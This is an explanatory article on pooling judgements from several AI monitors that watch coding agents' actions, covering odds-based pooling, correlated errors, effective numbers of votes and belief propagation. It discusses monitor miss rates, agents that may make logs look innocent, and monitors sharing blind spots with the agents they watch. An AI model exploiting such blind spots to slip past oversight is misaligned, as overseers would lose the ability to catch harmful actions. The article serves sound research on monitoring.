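# Exchanging estimates among imperfect AI monitors: combined judgement and correlated errors

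## What are AI monitors, and what does it mean for them to exchange estimates?

An AI monitor is an AI system that estimates whether another system's output is correct, safe or honest. Usually both systems are language models. Monitors matter more as AI agents (language models that run commands, edit files and send messages over many steps) take more actions than people can check carefully. Anthropic, the company behind the coding agent Claude Code, at first asked users to approve commands and file changes one by one. Users accepted 93% of the requests, and many stopped looking closely at what they approved, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic then built a mode in which a second model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, and blocks or allows the action. This mode is now the default for most of the company's subscribers (*Auto mode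 is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

AI monitors make mistakes, and an obvious remedy is to use several. Each monitor can report once, with a rule combining the reports, or the monitors can see one another's estimates and revise their own. Whether the group judges better than its best member depends on how the monitors share their estimates and on whether they tend to make mistakes on the same items, which statisticians call correlated errors.

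### Three monitors and one log

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches", meaning abandoned lines of work in a code repository. The agent lists the branches on the shared server and deletes those whose names match a pattern. Anthropic describes a similar case, in which the user may have wanted to delete only the copies on their own machine. Three monitors, A, B and C, read the log of these actions and estimate the probability that the deletion was harmful. A gives 80%, B gives 75% and C gives 33%, and someone then has to combine these estimates into one.

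*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) defines a monitor as a language model paired with a prompt, so one model with two different prompts counts as two monitors. The model writes some reasoning and then a suspicion score from 1 to 10. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test set of agent action logs, uses a scale from 0 to 100 and instructs the model to treat the score as a probability, with 50 meaning complete uncertainty.

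An instruction of this kind does not make the number a probability. The scores are probabilities only if, for example, about 80 of every 100 logs scored 80 are harmful, and only a test against known answers can establish that. Small technical choices also affect what a score means. In the 1-to-10 scheme, the researchers enter a 5 whenever the model refuses to answer or produces no readable score, so the data do not distinguish a refusal from a middling estimate.

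### Missed harm and false alarms

A monitor can err by letting a harmful action through (a missed harm, or false negative) or by flagging a harmless one (a false alarm, or false positive). The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that get through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags. A single accuracy figure combines these rates in proportions that depend on how common harmful actions are.

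*PreAct-Bench* contains a worked example. Out of 100 items, 8 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harm and correctly passes 90% of harmless items will flag about 7 of the 8, along with about 9 of the other 92. Only 44% of its flags are right. Its accuracy is 90%, which sounds good until one notices that a monitor that never flags anything would score 92% on the same items. (The 8% is the share of malicious requests among user queries in deployed systems. The researchers borrow it as the closest available stand-in for the rate at which agents misbehave, and they acknowledge that the two are not the same.)

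Two monitors can also have the same accuracy but make different errors. Suppose half of a set of logs are harmful. Monitor A flags 60% of the harmful logs and 20% of the harmless ones, for an accuracy of 70%. Monitor B flags 80% of the harmful logs and 40% of the harmless ones, also for an accuracy of 70%. But a flag from Monitor A is stronger evidence of harm, and a pass from Monitor B is stronger evidence of safety. Anyone combining their reports therefore needs to know each monitor's detection rate and false alarm rate.

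Designers can usually reduce false alarms by accepting more misses, or the reverse. The Claude Code monitor works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, answers yes or no. If it flags an action, the same model reviews the action again and reasons before deciding. Alone, the filter blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a set of real dangerous ones. With the second stage added, Anthropic measured false alarms at 0.4% and misses at 17%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed harm is than an interruption, which accuracy figures don't measure.

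### From reports to odds

The standard way to weigh a report uses odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, so 80% corresponds to odds of 4 (four to one) and 50% to odds of 1, or even odds. The likelihood ratio of a report is the number of times more probable that report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule then takes a very short form:

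posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are those that hold before the report comes in, and the posterior odds are those that hold after it. For a monitor that simply flags or passes, the two error rates fix both likelihood ratios. A flag has the ratio of the catch rate to the false-alarm rate, and a pass has the ratio of the miss rate to the rate of correct passes. Here are error rates that would produce the three estimates in the branch-deletion case, if each monitor starts from even odds:

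| Monitor | Flags harmful logs | Flags harmless logs | Report on this log | Likelihood ratio | Estimate from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | flag | 0.80 / 0.20 = 4 | 80% |
| B | 60% | 20% | flag | 0.60 / 0.20 = 3 | 75% |
| C | 60% | 20% | pass | 0.40 / 0.80 = 1/2 | 33% |

If the prior odds of harm are even, A's flag raises them to 4 and B's flag multiplies them by 3. The resulting odds of 12 give a probability of 12/13, or 92.3%, which is higher than either monitor's own estimate. Averaging the two estimates would give 77.5%, but an average treats them as competing measurements of one quantity, whereas Bayes' rule treats them as separate pieces of evidence for the same conclusion. C's pass then halves the odds to 6, a probability of 85.7%. A majority vote would return "harmful" by two to one and ignore the strength of each monitor's evidence.

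Many methods work with the logarithm of the odds, because multiplication then becomes addition. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends this form mainly because it gives a feel for the strength of evidence, since each report moves the total up or down by a fixed amount. With natural logarithms, A contributes +1.39, B +1.10 and C −0.69. The sum is 1.79, the logarithm of 6. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) writes the same sum for any number of AI judges and shows that it is a weighted vote, in which a judge's two error rates determine its weight. The weight is positive for a judge that does better than guessing and negative for one that does worse, so a "yes" from the worse judge counts as evidence for "no".

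Assuming even prior odds simplifies the arithmetic but makes the monitors look better. If 8% of such deletions are harmful, the prior odds are 8 to 92, and the two flags that gave 92.3% now give 51%. The prior can also cause an error when monitors report probabilities instead of flags. Starting from 8%, A would report about 26% and B about 21%. Multiplying the odds behind those two numbers gives a probability of about 8%, roughly where we started, because both reports include the low prior and the product counts it twice. To correct this, the pooling rule has to divide the product by the prior odds.

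### What the multiplication assumes

Multiplying 4 by 3 is valid only if A and B are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the log is harmful, A's report gives no further information about B's. Two good monitors can meet this condition and still agree often, because both respond to the truth. Their reports must be unrelated only when we look at the harmful logs and the harmless logs separately.

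The table shows where the 12 comes from. If A and B are conditionally independent, both flag 0.80 × 0.60 = 48% of harmful logs and 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of harmless ones, and 48 divided by 4 is 12. Now suppose that the same harmless features tend to set off both monitors, so that both flag 10% of harmless logs. Each monitor still has a false-alarm rate of 20%, so testing either one alone would not reveal the overlap. But the likelihood ratio of a double flag falls to 48/10 = 4.8, and the right estimate falls from 92.3% to 82.8%. In the extreme case, B is a copy of A, so its flag adds no information and the right estimate stays at 80%. Treating the two flags as independent would mean multiplying 4 by 4, which would give an estimate of 94%.

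Dependence between judges can reverse the combined verdict as well as inflate confidence in it. Balasubramanian and colleagues construct a case with three judges and even prior odds in which two judges usually vote alike and the third seldom says "yes" alongside either of them. On one item, the third judge and one of the pair say "yes", and the other member of the pair says "no". Multiplying likelihood ratios from the judges' true individual error rates gives a 96.8% probability that "yes" is correct, but the full joint probabilities give 3.8%. This pattern of votes is rare whatever the truth is, but it is about 25 times rarer when the truth is "yes", which the individual error rates don't show. The example uses numbers chosen to make the point, so it shows that such a reversal is possible, but not how often it happens with real monitors.

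### Pooling once, or passing estimates back

In single pooling, each monitor reads the log alone and sends one report to an aggregation rule, such as the multiplication above or a majority vote. No monitor receives the others' reports.

In repeated exchange, the estimates go back to the monitors, which revise them, perhaps several times. Suppose C learns what A and B reported and gives both reports full weight. Its odds rise from 1/2 to 6, a probability of 85.7%, and A and B reach the same figure in the same way. Exchanging these revised estimates would add no information. If C treated A's new 85.7% as further evidence, it would count all three original reports again, including its own. Belief propagation, a message-passing method from statistics and coding theory, has a rule meant to prevent this.

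Monitors can also exchange reasons, in which case a further round may add information. If A writes that some of the deleted branches belonged to other people, C can check the log. Sakib and Das (2026) set up such an exchange in *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*. Two language models answer a question separately, each reads the other's reasoning and answers again, and a third model reads the whole record and decides. The same reasoning that corrects one model can mislead another that was initially right. Sakib and Das therefore count corrected and spoiled answers separately, since ten of each would leave accuracy unchanged.

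In *From Talking Words to Sharing Thoughts* (Mehrabi, Haeri Boroujeni and Razi, 2026), the models never converse. Each model answers once, by giving probabilities for the possible answers. A program then adjusts these probabilities over several rounds without calling the models again, and skips the rounds if the models already agree. How far a model's estimate can move depends on a trust ratio, which combines the model's past reliability with its confidence on the question at hand. Part of the motive is to reduce the number of model calls, since one text-based system can need 19 for a single question, according to the paper. Delay would matter even more for a monitor like the one in Claude Code, which has to decide before the action runs.

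A third arrangement also revises how much each monitor is trusted. The classic version, which Balasubramanian and colleagues use as a baseline, is a method that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979 for observers of unknown accuracy. It starts with a guess about which items are harmful, measures each monitor's error rates against that guess, reweights the reports, makes a new guess, and repeats until the results stop changing. This requires many logs. If C keeps passing logs that A and B flag, C's weight will drop, which is justified only if A and B were right.

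### How close the evidence comes to a live agent

Theory gives exact answers about monitors whose error rates and dependence the researcher has specified. Simulation also starts from a known model, but draws artificial reports from it, and the researcher can vary the dependence. Neither method can show which kind of dependence real monitors have.

Most experiments on exchange use question-answering benchmarks. Mehrabi and colleagues test on multiple-choice examinations. Sakib and Das discuss runtime monitoring but use quiz questions on cybersecurity, machine learning and networking. Unlike action logs, these questions come with a short list of options and a known answer. An agent may also have reasons to make its log look innocent. Grading benchmarks are somewhat closer to monitoring because the models judge text that someone else produced. Balasubramanian and colleagues use six models to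 decide whether a passage is relevant to a question, whether a comment is toxic and whether a news summary is accurate. These judgements have the same form as a monitor's, but the texts are short and the verdicts have no consequences.

*PreAct-Bench* contains 1,000 action sequences and shows the monitor only the steps before the first openly unethical one. A language model wrote all the sequences, each five to ten steps long, and the researchers warn that real deception by deployed agents may be easier or harder to spot. Human annotators agreed only moderately about which sequences were leading to unethical actions, so the labels that define an "error" are partly a matter of judgement.

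The evidence from live agents concerns a single monitoring system, with no exchange between monitors. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents. It had only 52 real dangerous actions for measuring misses, because an agent must first attempt something dangerous and someone must notice. It therefore added 1,000 invented attempts to leak data. The full system missed 5.7% of the invented attempts and 17% of the real dangerous actions. In later tests, the miss rate was 7% on attacks that the safety company Apollo Research had inserted into coding sessions. Anthropic cautions against reading that as the rate on real traffic.

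## How much can be gained by pooling monitors that share errors?

The classic argument for pooling is a jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. As Kohli summarises it in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), if each juror is right more often than not and the jurors err independently, the accuracy of a majority vote rises towards 100% as the jury grows. Independence again means conditional independence.

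If three monitors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 51.2%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With nine such monitors, the majority is right 98.0% of the time, so its error rate is a tenth of a single monitor's. If real monitors' errors were independent, a few extra model calls would be enough to reach almost any desired reliability.

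### When the best member should decide alone

Pooling can fail even without shared errors. Suppose one monitor is right with probability p and two weaker ones are each right with probability w. The majority overrules the strong monitor only when both weaker monitors vote against it. That corrects an error with probability (1 − p)w² and spoils a correct verdict with probability p(1 − w)². The vote therefore beats the strong monitor only if the first quantity is larger, which rearranges to

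w / (1 − w) > √( p / (1 − p) )

A majority vote with two weaker monitors beats the strong monitor alone only if each weaker monitor's odds of being right exceed the square root of the strong monitor's odds. A 90% monitor has odds of 9, and the square root is 3, so each partner must be right more than 75% of the time. With two 70% partners the majority is right 86.8% of the time, and with two 80% partners it is right 92.8% of the time. A 99% monitor needs partners that are right more than about 91% of the time.

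Mehrabi and colleagues give the same condition as an upper limit on w below which the vote does harm:

w < ( p − √(p(1 − p)) ) / (2p − 1)

They call this loss "anchor corruption", where the anchor is the strongest model. The calculation treats every verdict as either right or wrong. But on a question with many options, two weak models may choose different wrong answers and so not form a majority.

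A weighted vote avoids the problem in principle. With the log-odds weights introduced earlier, the 90% monitor gets a weight of 2.20 and a 75% monitor gets 1.10, so two 75% monitors together balance the strong one. If the weaker monitors are less accurate than that, they can never outvote the strong monitor, and the panel always returns its verdict. But setting the weights requires knowing each monitor's accuracy, and measuring that requires items with known answers.

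Condorcet's theorem also implies that majority voting lowers accuracy when independent monitors are each right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority vote of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority vote of nine is right 26.7% of the time. Reversing the verdicts of a monitor that is reliably worse than a coin toss would make them useful, but it is hard to tell such a monitor from one that is guessing.

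*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) shows this difficulty on a task close to the harder kinds of oversight. Models had to pick which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher had preferred, so guessing would score 50%. Scores from other researchers matched the recorded preferences 77% of the time, while the models ranged from about 41% to 60%. With only 92 pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by roughly ten points either way. The 41% model may be worse than chance or may be guessing, so reversing its answers might gain nothing. Only Anthropic's Fable 5, at 60%, did better than chance, and only narrowly.

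By Condorcet's theorem, a majority vote of thirteen independent judges, each right 60% of the time, would match the researchers' 77% accuracy. But thirteen runs of Fable 5 would not be independent, and several models would probably share the errors that Baig and colleagues describe. Each proposal responded to a prompt that posed a research question. The models were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt, but many did so anyway when both proposals in a pair responded to the same prompt. Removing the prompt raised accuracy on such pairs by 17 points, though there were only 18 of them.

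The labels are also uncertain. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, one researcher's preferences matched those of others only 53% of the time. The 77% applies to pairs that remained after the discussion, where confidence was strong and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Researchers had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals on their own, about six minutes each. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

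### The effective number of votes

Overlapping errors can make a panel less accurate. In the panel with one 90% monitor and two 80% monitors, suppose the two weaker ones are copies that always vote alike. They form the majority every time, so the panel is right 80% of the time instead of 92.8%. Most overlap is less extreme, and survey statistics has a method for expressing it as an equivalent number of independent votes.

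Record each monitor's error on an item as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let σ² be the variance of this error across items, and let ρ be the correlation between any two monitors' errors. The sum of k such errors has k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ². Averaging divides the total by k², so the variance of the panel's average error is

σ² (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

For n independent monitors the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes:

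n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The k monitors count as k votes when ρ is 0 and as one vote when ρ is 1. As k grows, the number of votes approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.25, nine monitors count as three votes, and adding more can never bring the total above four. This ceiling assumes that each new monitor is as correlated with the panel as the existing ones are, so adding a monitor whose errors are less correlated with the panel's can raise it.

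The formula describes the panel's average error, but many panels decide by majority, and pairwise correlation alone does not determine how often a majority is wrong. The table below shows four sets of three monitors in which each monitor is right 80% of the time. The two middle rows have the same pairwise correlation of 0.25, so both have two effective votes.

| How the errors fall | None wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | All wrong | Majority right | Share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong |
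|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 51.2% | 38.4% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 89.6% | 1.5% |
| Together in threes (ρ = 0.25) | 56% | 36% | 0% | 8% | 92% | 12.5% |
| Together in pairs (ρ = 0.25) | 64% | 12% | 24% | 0% | 76% | 0% |
| Identically (ρ = 1) | 80% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 80% | 20% |

The majority does worse than a single monitor when errors coincide in pairs, but slightly better than an independent panel when they coincide in threes. In the second case, the shared errors are concentrated on a few items, and the vote can correct the isolated mistakes elsewhere. But a unanimous verdict is then wrong one time in eight, and unanimity would tempt someone to stop checking. The effective number of votes is a useful warning, but it is no substitute for examining the joint errors.

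The effect of shared errors also depends on how the system uses the monitors' reports. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of harmful actions and flag 20% of harmless ones, and the system blocks any action that either monitor flags. Both monitors miss a harmful action 4% of the time if their misses are independent and 20% of the time if their misses always coincide. The system blocks a harmless action 36% of the time if false alarms are independent and 20% of the time if they always coincide. Completely shared errors therefore let through five times as many harmful actions but reduce the number of harmless actions blocked by nearly half.

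Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, prove a general version of this for teams of agents that act on guesses about one another. Errors that tend to occur together reduce the team's benefit if each extra error does more damage when others are already present, and increase it if each extra error does less. They also prove that when errors interact in this way, accuracy alone cannot determine whether acting on the guesses will help, because two systems can be equally accurate on every guess and yet one gains on average while the other loses.

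### How often language models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured the overlap in models' errors on a larger scale than any earlier study. They used the answers that 349 models gave to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that 71 models gave to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

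When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42.3%, while chance would give 12.7%. Agreement exceeded chance for every pair of models on Hugging Face and for 97.5% of pairs on Helm. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them.

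The chance baseline favours the claim of overlap because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and even two students who had never met would fall for the same well-designed distractor. The overlap also varies widely between questions. *MMLU-Pro*, a set of more than 12,000 hard questions, contains 160 that all 37 models in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) answered incorrectly. On these, random choice would put about 23% of the models on the most popular wrong answer. The actual shares were spread fairly evenly between that level and 100%.

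More accurate models share more errors. In a regression on the Helm data, agreement on wrong answers is 13.5 percentage points higher when both models' accuracy is one standard deviation above average, but only 2.2 points higher when they share a developer. In the Hugging Face data, accuracy adds about 5 points, less than a shared developer (6.6) or a shared architecture (7.6). Part of the accuracy effect may come from faulty answer keys. When the key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right answer and be marked as sharing an error.

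Goel and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different measure, called CAPA. As Kim and colleagues describe it, CAPA corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probabilities that models assign to all the options. Using probabilities matters for monitors that report estimates. Two monitors that put the probability of harm at 51% and 49% would return opposite verdicts, so comparing only their verdicts would miss that their estimates are almost the same. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

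Kim and colleagues show how such favouritism can arise without any preference. They used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Whenever the judge and the model under test chose the same wrong option, the judge marked it correct. Each judge therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially models from the same company. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A monitor that shares errors with the agent it watches would likewise approve those errors, and adding more monitors with the same errors would not help.

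### Nine judges worth about two votes

Agreement on wrong answers is a poor measure for yes-or-no verdicts, because two monitors that are both wrong about whether an action was harmful necessarily agree. The better measure is whether they err on the same items, which is the correlation the effective-votes formula requires.

Kohli measured it for nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, *MNLI*, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. *SNLI* is the same task with different sentences, and *AlphaNLI* asks which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. For these three tests, 100 people had labelled each item, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct. A fourth test, *RewardBench*, asks which of two AI responses is better, so it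 comes closest to monitoring. Each test had 1,000 items.

| Test | Effective votes | Majority vote of nine | Best single judge | Majority vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MNLI* | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| *SNLI* | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| *AlphaNLI* | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| *RewardBench* | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On *MNLI* the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The formula therefore gives nine judges the value of 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes, with a limit of about 2.6 however many judges are added. Five judges already provide 1.96 votes on average, so the last four add little. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors were close to those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

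The best judge is a demanding baseline, because nobody can identify it without labels. The nine judges' error rates on *MNLI* imply a mean accuracy of 67.5%, so the vote was about 4.5 points more accurate than a judge picked at random would be on average. According to Kohli, earlier work found that panels do well because it compared them with the average judge. Pooling can still help when you don't know which monitor is best, but a panel of this kind may add nothing if you have enough labelled items to find out.

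*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result from a very different test. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but that is hardly a realistic target, since choosing the right model for each question would require knowing the answer.

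Kohli also tried to recover the loss with other aggregation rules. The Dawid–Skene method, which needs no labels, scored 70.7% on *MNLI*, below the plain majority vote, probably because it gives less weight to judges that dissent from a shared mistake. On *AlphaNLI* it gained 0.8 points, about a tenth of the gap to the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Weighting judges by their accuracy, which requires labels, scored 72.2% on *MNLI* and made no difference on the other three tests.

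Weights based on the correlations raised the panel's accuracy on *RewardBench* from 92.7% to 94.1%, closing about a fifth of the distance, but lowered it on *AlphaNLI* from 88.7% to 86.2%. Kohli concludes that the limit lies in the judges, not the rule. That holds for the rules in this comparison, though a rule that models the dependence between judges more fully might recover more.

The errors were concentrated on a small group of items. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 *MNLI* items, where independence would predict fewer than one. They all gave the same label on 319 items, and that label was wrong on 29 of them. Unanimous verdicts were therefore wrong 9.1% of the time, against about 0.02% under independence, so assuming independence would understate the risk of error by a factor of several hundred.

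Some of these errors are debatable. Of the 51 items, 36 came from the third of the test on which the human annotators disagreed most, and on 22 no label received even half of the human votes. But the judges also leaned toward calling pairs of sentences contradictory, which ambiguity alone would not produce. About half of the 51 errors were pairs wrongly labelled contradictory, although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the correct labels.

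### Separating hard items from other shared causes

Monitors' errors can be correlated simply because they judge the same items. Suppose half of all logs are easy, with each monitor right 95% of the time, and half are hard, with each right 65% of the time. Each monitor's overall accuracy is 80%, and within each group the monitors err independently. Across all logs, however, their errors have a correlation of 0.14, because a mistake by one monitor suggests that the log is hard and that the others are more likely to be wrong too. A majority of three is therefore right 85.6% of the time, compared with 89.6% if errors were independent across all logs. If there are logs on which every monitor is more often wrong than right, a larger panel makes a wrong verdict on them more likely.

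Monitors' errors may overlap because the items are hard or because the monitors share a defect. The cause doesn't matter to someone who just wants a verdict, but it matters a great deal for the remedy. A different model may lack the defect, but it will still have trouble judging an item whose log is vague.

Kohli separated the two by sorting items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed, and measuring each judge's error pattern within each group. A simulation then drew the nine votes independently from those patterns, so the simulated judges shared the difficulty of each group but had no other connection. This produced the 94.0% in the table. Shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between that figure and the real 72.0%, or 13.5% with ten groups. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, which reduced the average correlation from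 0.391 to 0.060.

Beaumaster and Schrater reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their newest measurements use Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give one another hints. Each player in their version followed one of two hint conventions, and the language models read the opening rounds of 250 games and inferred which convention each player followed. For every Claude model, three copies all misread the same player 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which the chance of an error depends only on how hard each player is to classify and how accurate each language model is overall. This statistical model predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the independent rate, so shared difficulty accounted for most of the overlap.

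The two studies define difficulty differently. Kohli bases it on human disagreement, whereas Beaumaster and Schrater infer it from the language models' own errors. An item that every model gets wrong but no human does would count as easy in Kohli's study, so the overlap in errors there looks like a defect of the models. The same item would count as hard in Beaumaster and Schrater's Hanabi study, where high difficulty may therefore reflect something all the models learned from similar data. Neither number is a clean estimate of how much overlap a truly different monitor would remove.

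Still, the Hanabi study shows that errors overlap more as models improve. When the models had some evidence about a player, the error rate fell from 32% for GPT-5.4-mini to 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, but the rate at which three copies were all wrong fell only from 16% to 9%. If the copies' errors had been independent, that rate would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%. Beaumaster and Schrater define the effective number differently from Kohli, as the number of independent observers that would all be wrong as often as the copies are. On that definition, three copies of GPT-5.4-mini are worth 1.64 observers, while three copies of Opus 5.5 are worth only 1.11 because they nearly always make the same mistakes.

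Mixing models helped a little. Members of teams drawn from four Claude models averaged 82.6% accuracy, against 88.5% for copies of Opus 5.5, but all three members were wrong together less often, 7.5% of the time against 9.0%. For the Opus 5.5 copies, joint errors were 1.66 times what difficulty and accuracy predicted, compared with 1.02 times for the mixed teams. Mixing therefore removed the errors peculiar to one model but left the larger share, which all the models had in common.

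### What makes monitors err together

Monitors may share errors because they have a common base model or developer. Kim and colleagues found more overlap within companies and architectures, but the effect was slight in Kohli's panel. The average correlation there was 0.389 between judges from different families and only 0.047 higher within a family. The three most correlated pairs were all judges from different companies, with the highest correlation, 0.603, between Claude and Gemini. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93. Choosing monitors from different companies may therefore add little diversity.

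Similar training data could explain the shared errors between different companies' models, and Kim and colleagues cite research that found similar internal representations in different models. But these studies compare outputs, so they can't trace a mistake back to the text that caused it. They also all use questions, short judgements or games, so errors could be more or less correlated between monitors reading an agent's log.

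The prompt can also cause shared errors. In the Hanabi games, when the models had no evidence about a player, they mostly named whichever convention the prompt listed first. Opus 5.5 did so in 89% of such answers. An easy way to disrupt this default is to swap the two labels for half of the copies in each team. When Beaumaster and Schrater did this, the teams still did worse in all 12 conditions than they would have with independent errors, although only three of the differences were statistically clear. Kohli found that rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels left the effective number of votes almost unchanged.

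Longer reasoning did not make the errors more independent either. When Kohli asked the judges to reason before answering, the average correlation rose from 0.391 to 0.456 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. In the Hanabi task, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per answer at maximum effort. It was no more accurate on players it had evidence about, and three copies were still equivalent to only 1.10 independent observers.

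Human reviewers may make a more independent panel than models, but they share errors too. Kohli estimates that human annotators supply between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the three language tests, about twice as many as the models. But this estimate comes from a simulation that drew ten labels for each item from the pooled answers of the 100 annotators. That method treats people as interchangeable, so it hides any tendency of particular people to err together. Beaumaster and Schrater used the records of individual people and found that three people were all wrong 39 times as often as independence predicts when labelling images. The figure was 2.7 times both for judging emotions in video clips and for forecasting world events.

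Judges who can see one another's estimates may be more likely to err together. In the forecasting data, forecasters on the same team, who could see one another's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as forecasters on different teams, and for groups of three the ratio was 1.21. The organisers may not have assigned people to teams at random, so some of the difference could reflect who joined which team. Forecasters who had received the same randomly assigned training were no more likely to err together than those with different training, once Beaumaster and Schrater had allowed for the difficulty of the questions and the accuracy of the people.

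## How can monitors pass estimates without counting evidence twice?

Exchanging estimates can mislead monitors even if their original errors were independent. Suppose A and B from the branch-deletion example have likelihood ratios of 4 and 3, even prior odds and conditionally independent reports. A sends its 4 to B, which multiplies it by 3 to get the correct combined odds of 12, a probability of 92.3%. B then sends the 12 back, and A multiplies it by its own 4, which the 12 already includes, to get odds of 48, or 98.0%. If they carry on, B reaches 144 and A reaches 576, although neither has looked at the log again. This repeated counting would make A and B just as certain if the deletion was harmless and both flags were false alarms.

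A gets the right answer if B removes A's contribution before replying. B divides 12 by 4 and returns 3, and A multiplies this by its own 4 to get 12. The 3 is called an extrinsic message because it leaves out what its recipient contributed. In another round, A would divide its 12 by B's 3 and send 4 again, so nothing would change and the exchange could stop. With log-odds, B subtracts instead of dividing. It takes A's 1.386 from its total of 2.485 and returns 1.099, the logarithm of 3.

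With more monitors, each recipient needs a different message. Suppose A, B and C stand in a line, with B in the middle, and C's pass has a likelihood ratio of 1/2. B's total is 4 × 3 × 1/2 = 6. B leaves out A's evidence when reporting to A, sending 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, and leaves out C's evidence when reporting to C, sending 4 × 3 = 12. All three monitors then arrive at 6.

In *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines* (1982), the computer scientist Judea Pearl described the echo problem. He wanted a network of small processors, each responsible for one unknown, to update one another without a central supervisor. But if one processor's stronger belief in a disease raised another's estimate of the chance of a symptom, and that higher estimate then strengthened the belief in the disease, the two could keep raising each other's estimates forever.

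In Pearl's scheme, a processor sends its full estimate to all the processors below it, and each recipient divides out its own contribution. B could do the same by sending its total of 6 to everyone. A would divide by 4 to get 1.5, and C would divide by 1/2 to get 12. Each recipient has to divide by the message the sender actually used, which is why Pearl's processors acknowledge what they receive. Suppose A rereads the log and lowers its ratio from 4 to 2, but B's latest total of 12 still includes the 4. If A divided by 2, it would get 6 instead of the correct 3.

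Division also assumes that B combined the evidence by multiplying, which a language model may not do. If B reads A's 80% and moves from 75% to 85%, its new odds are 5.67, and dividing by A's odds of 4 gives 1.42 instead of B's original 3. A safer procedure is to record B's estimate before B sees A's, then have a program multiply the odds.

### Belief propagation

The same rule works when there are many unknowns and the evidence about one bears on another. Belief propagation organises the calculation on a factor graph, which has two kinds of node, variables and checks. A variable is an unknown, such as whether a particular action was harmful. A check is a function that assigns a number to each combination of its variables' values, and the number is higher when the combination fits the evidence better. Each check is linked to each of its variables.

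A monitor's report is a check on a single variable. For instance, A's flag assigns 4 to "harmful" and 1 to "harmless". The prior can be a separate check on the same variable, so that it enters the calculation only once.

Every message is a list of numbers, one for each value that the variable can take. For a yes-or-no variable, only the ratio of the two numbers matters. Let q be a message from a variable to a check, and r a message from a check to a variable. A variable x sends to a check c the product of the messages from all its other checks:

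q(x → c) = ∏ r(d → x), over all checks d on x except c

If x has no other checks, the message is 1 for every value. A check c sends to x a sum over the possible values of its other variables:

r(c → x) = Σ c(x, y, z, …) × q(y → c) × q(z → c) × …, over all values of y, z, …

For each value of x, the check takes every combination of the other variables' values, multiplies a score for how well it fits the check by the messages from those variables, and adds up the products. This is why the algorithm is also called "sum-product".

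The final estimate for x multiplies all the incoming messages:

b(x) ∝ ∏ r(d → x), over all checks d on x

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to scale the numbers until they add up to 1.

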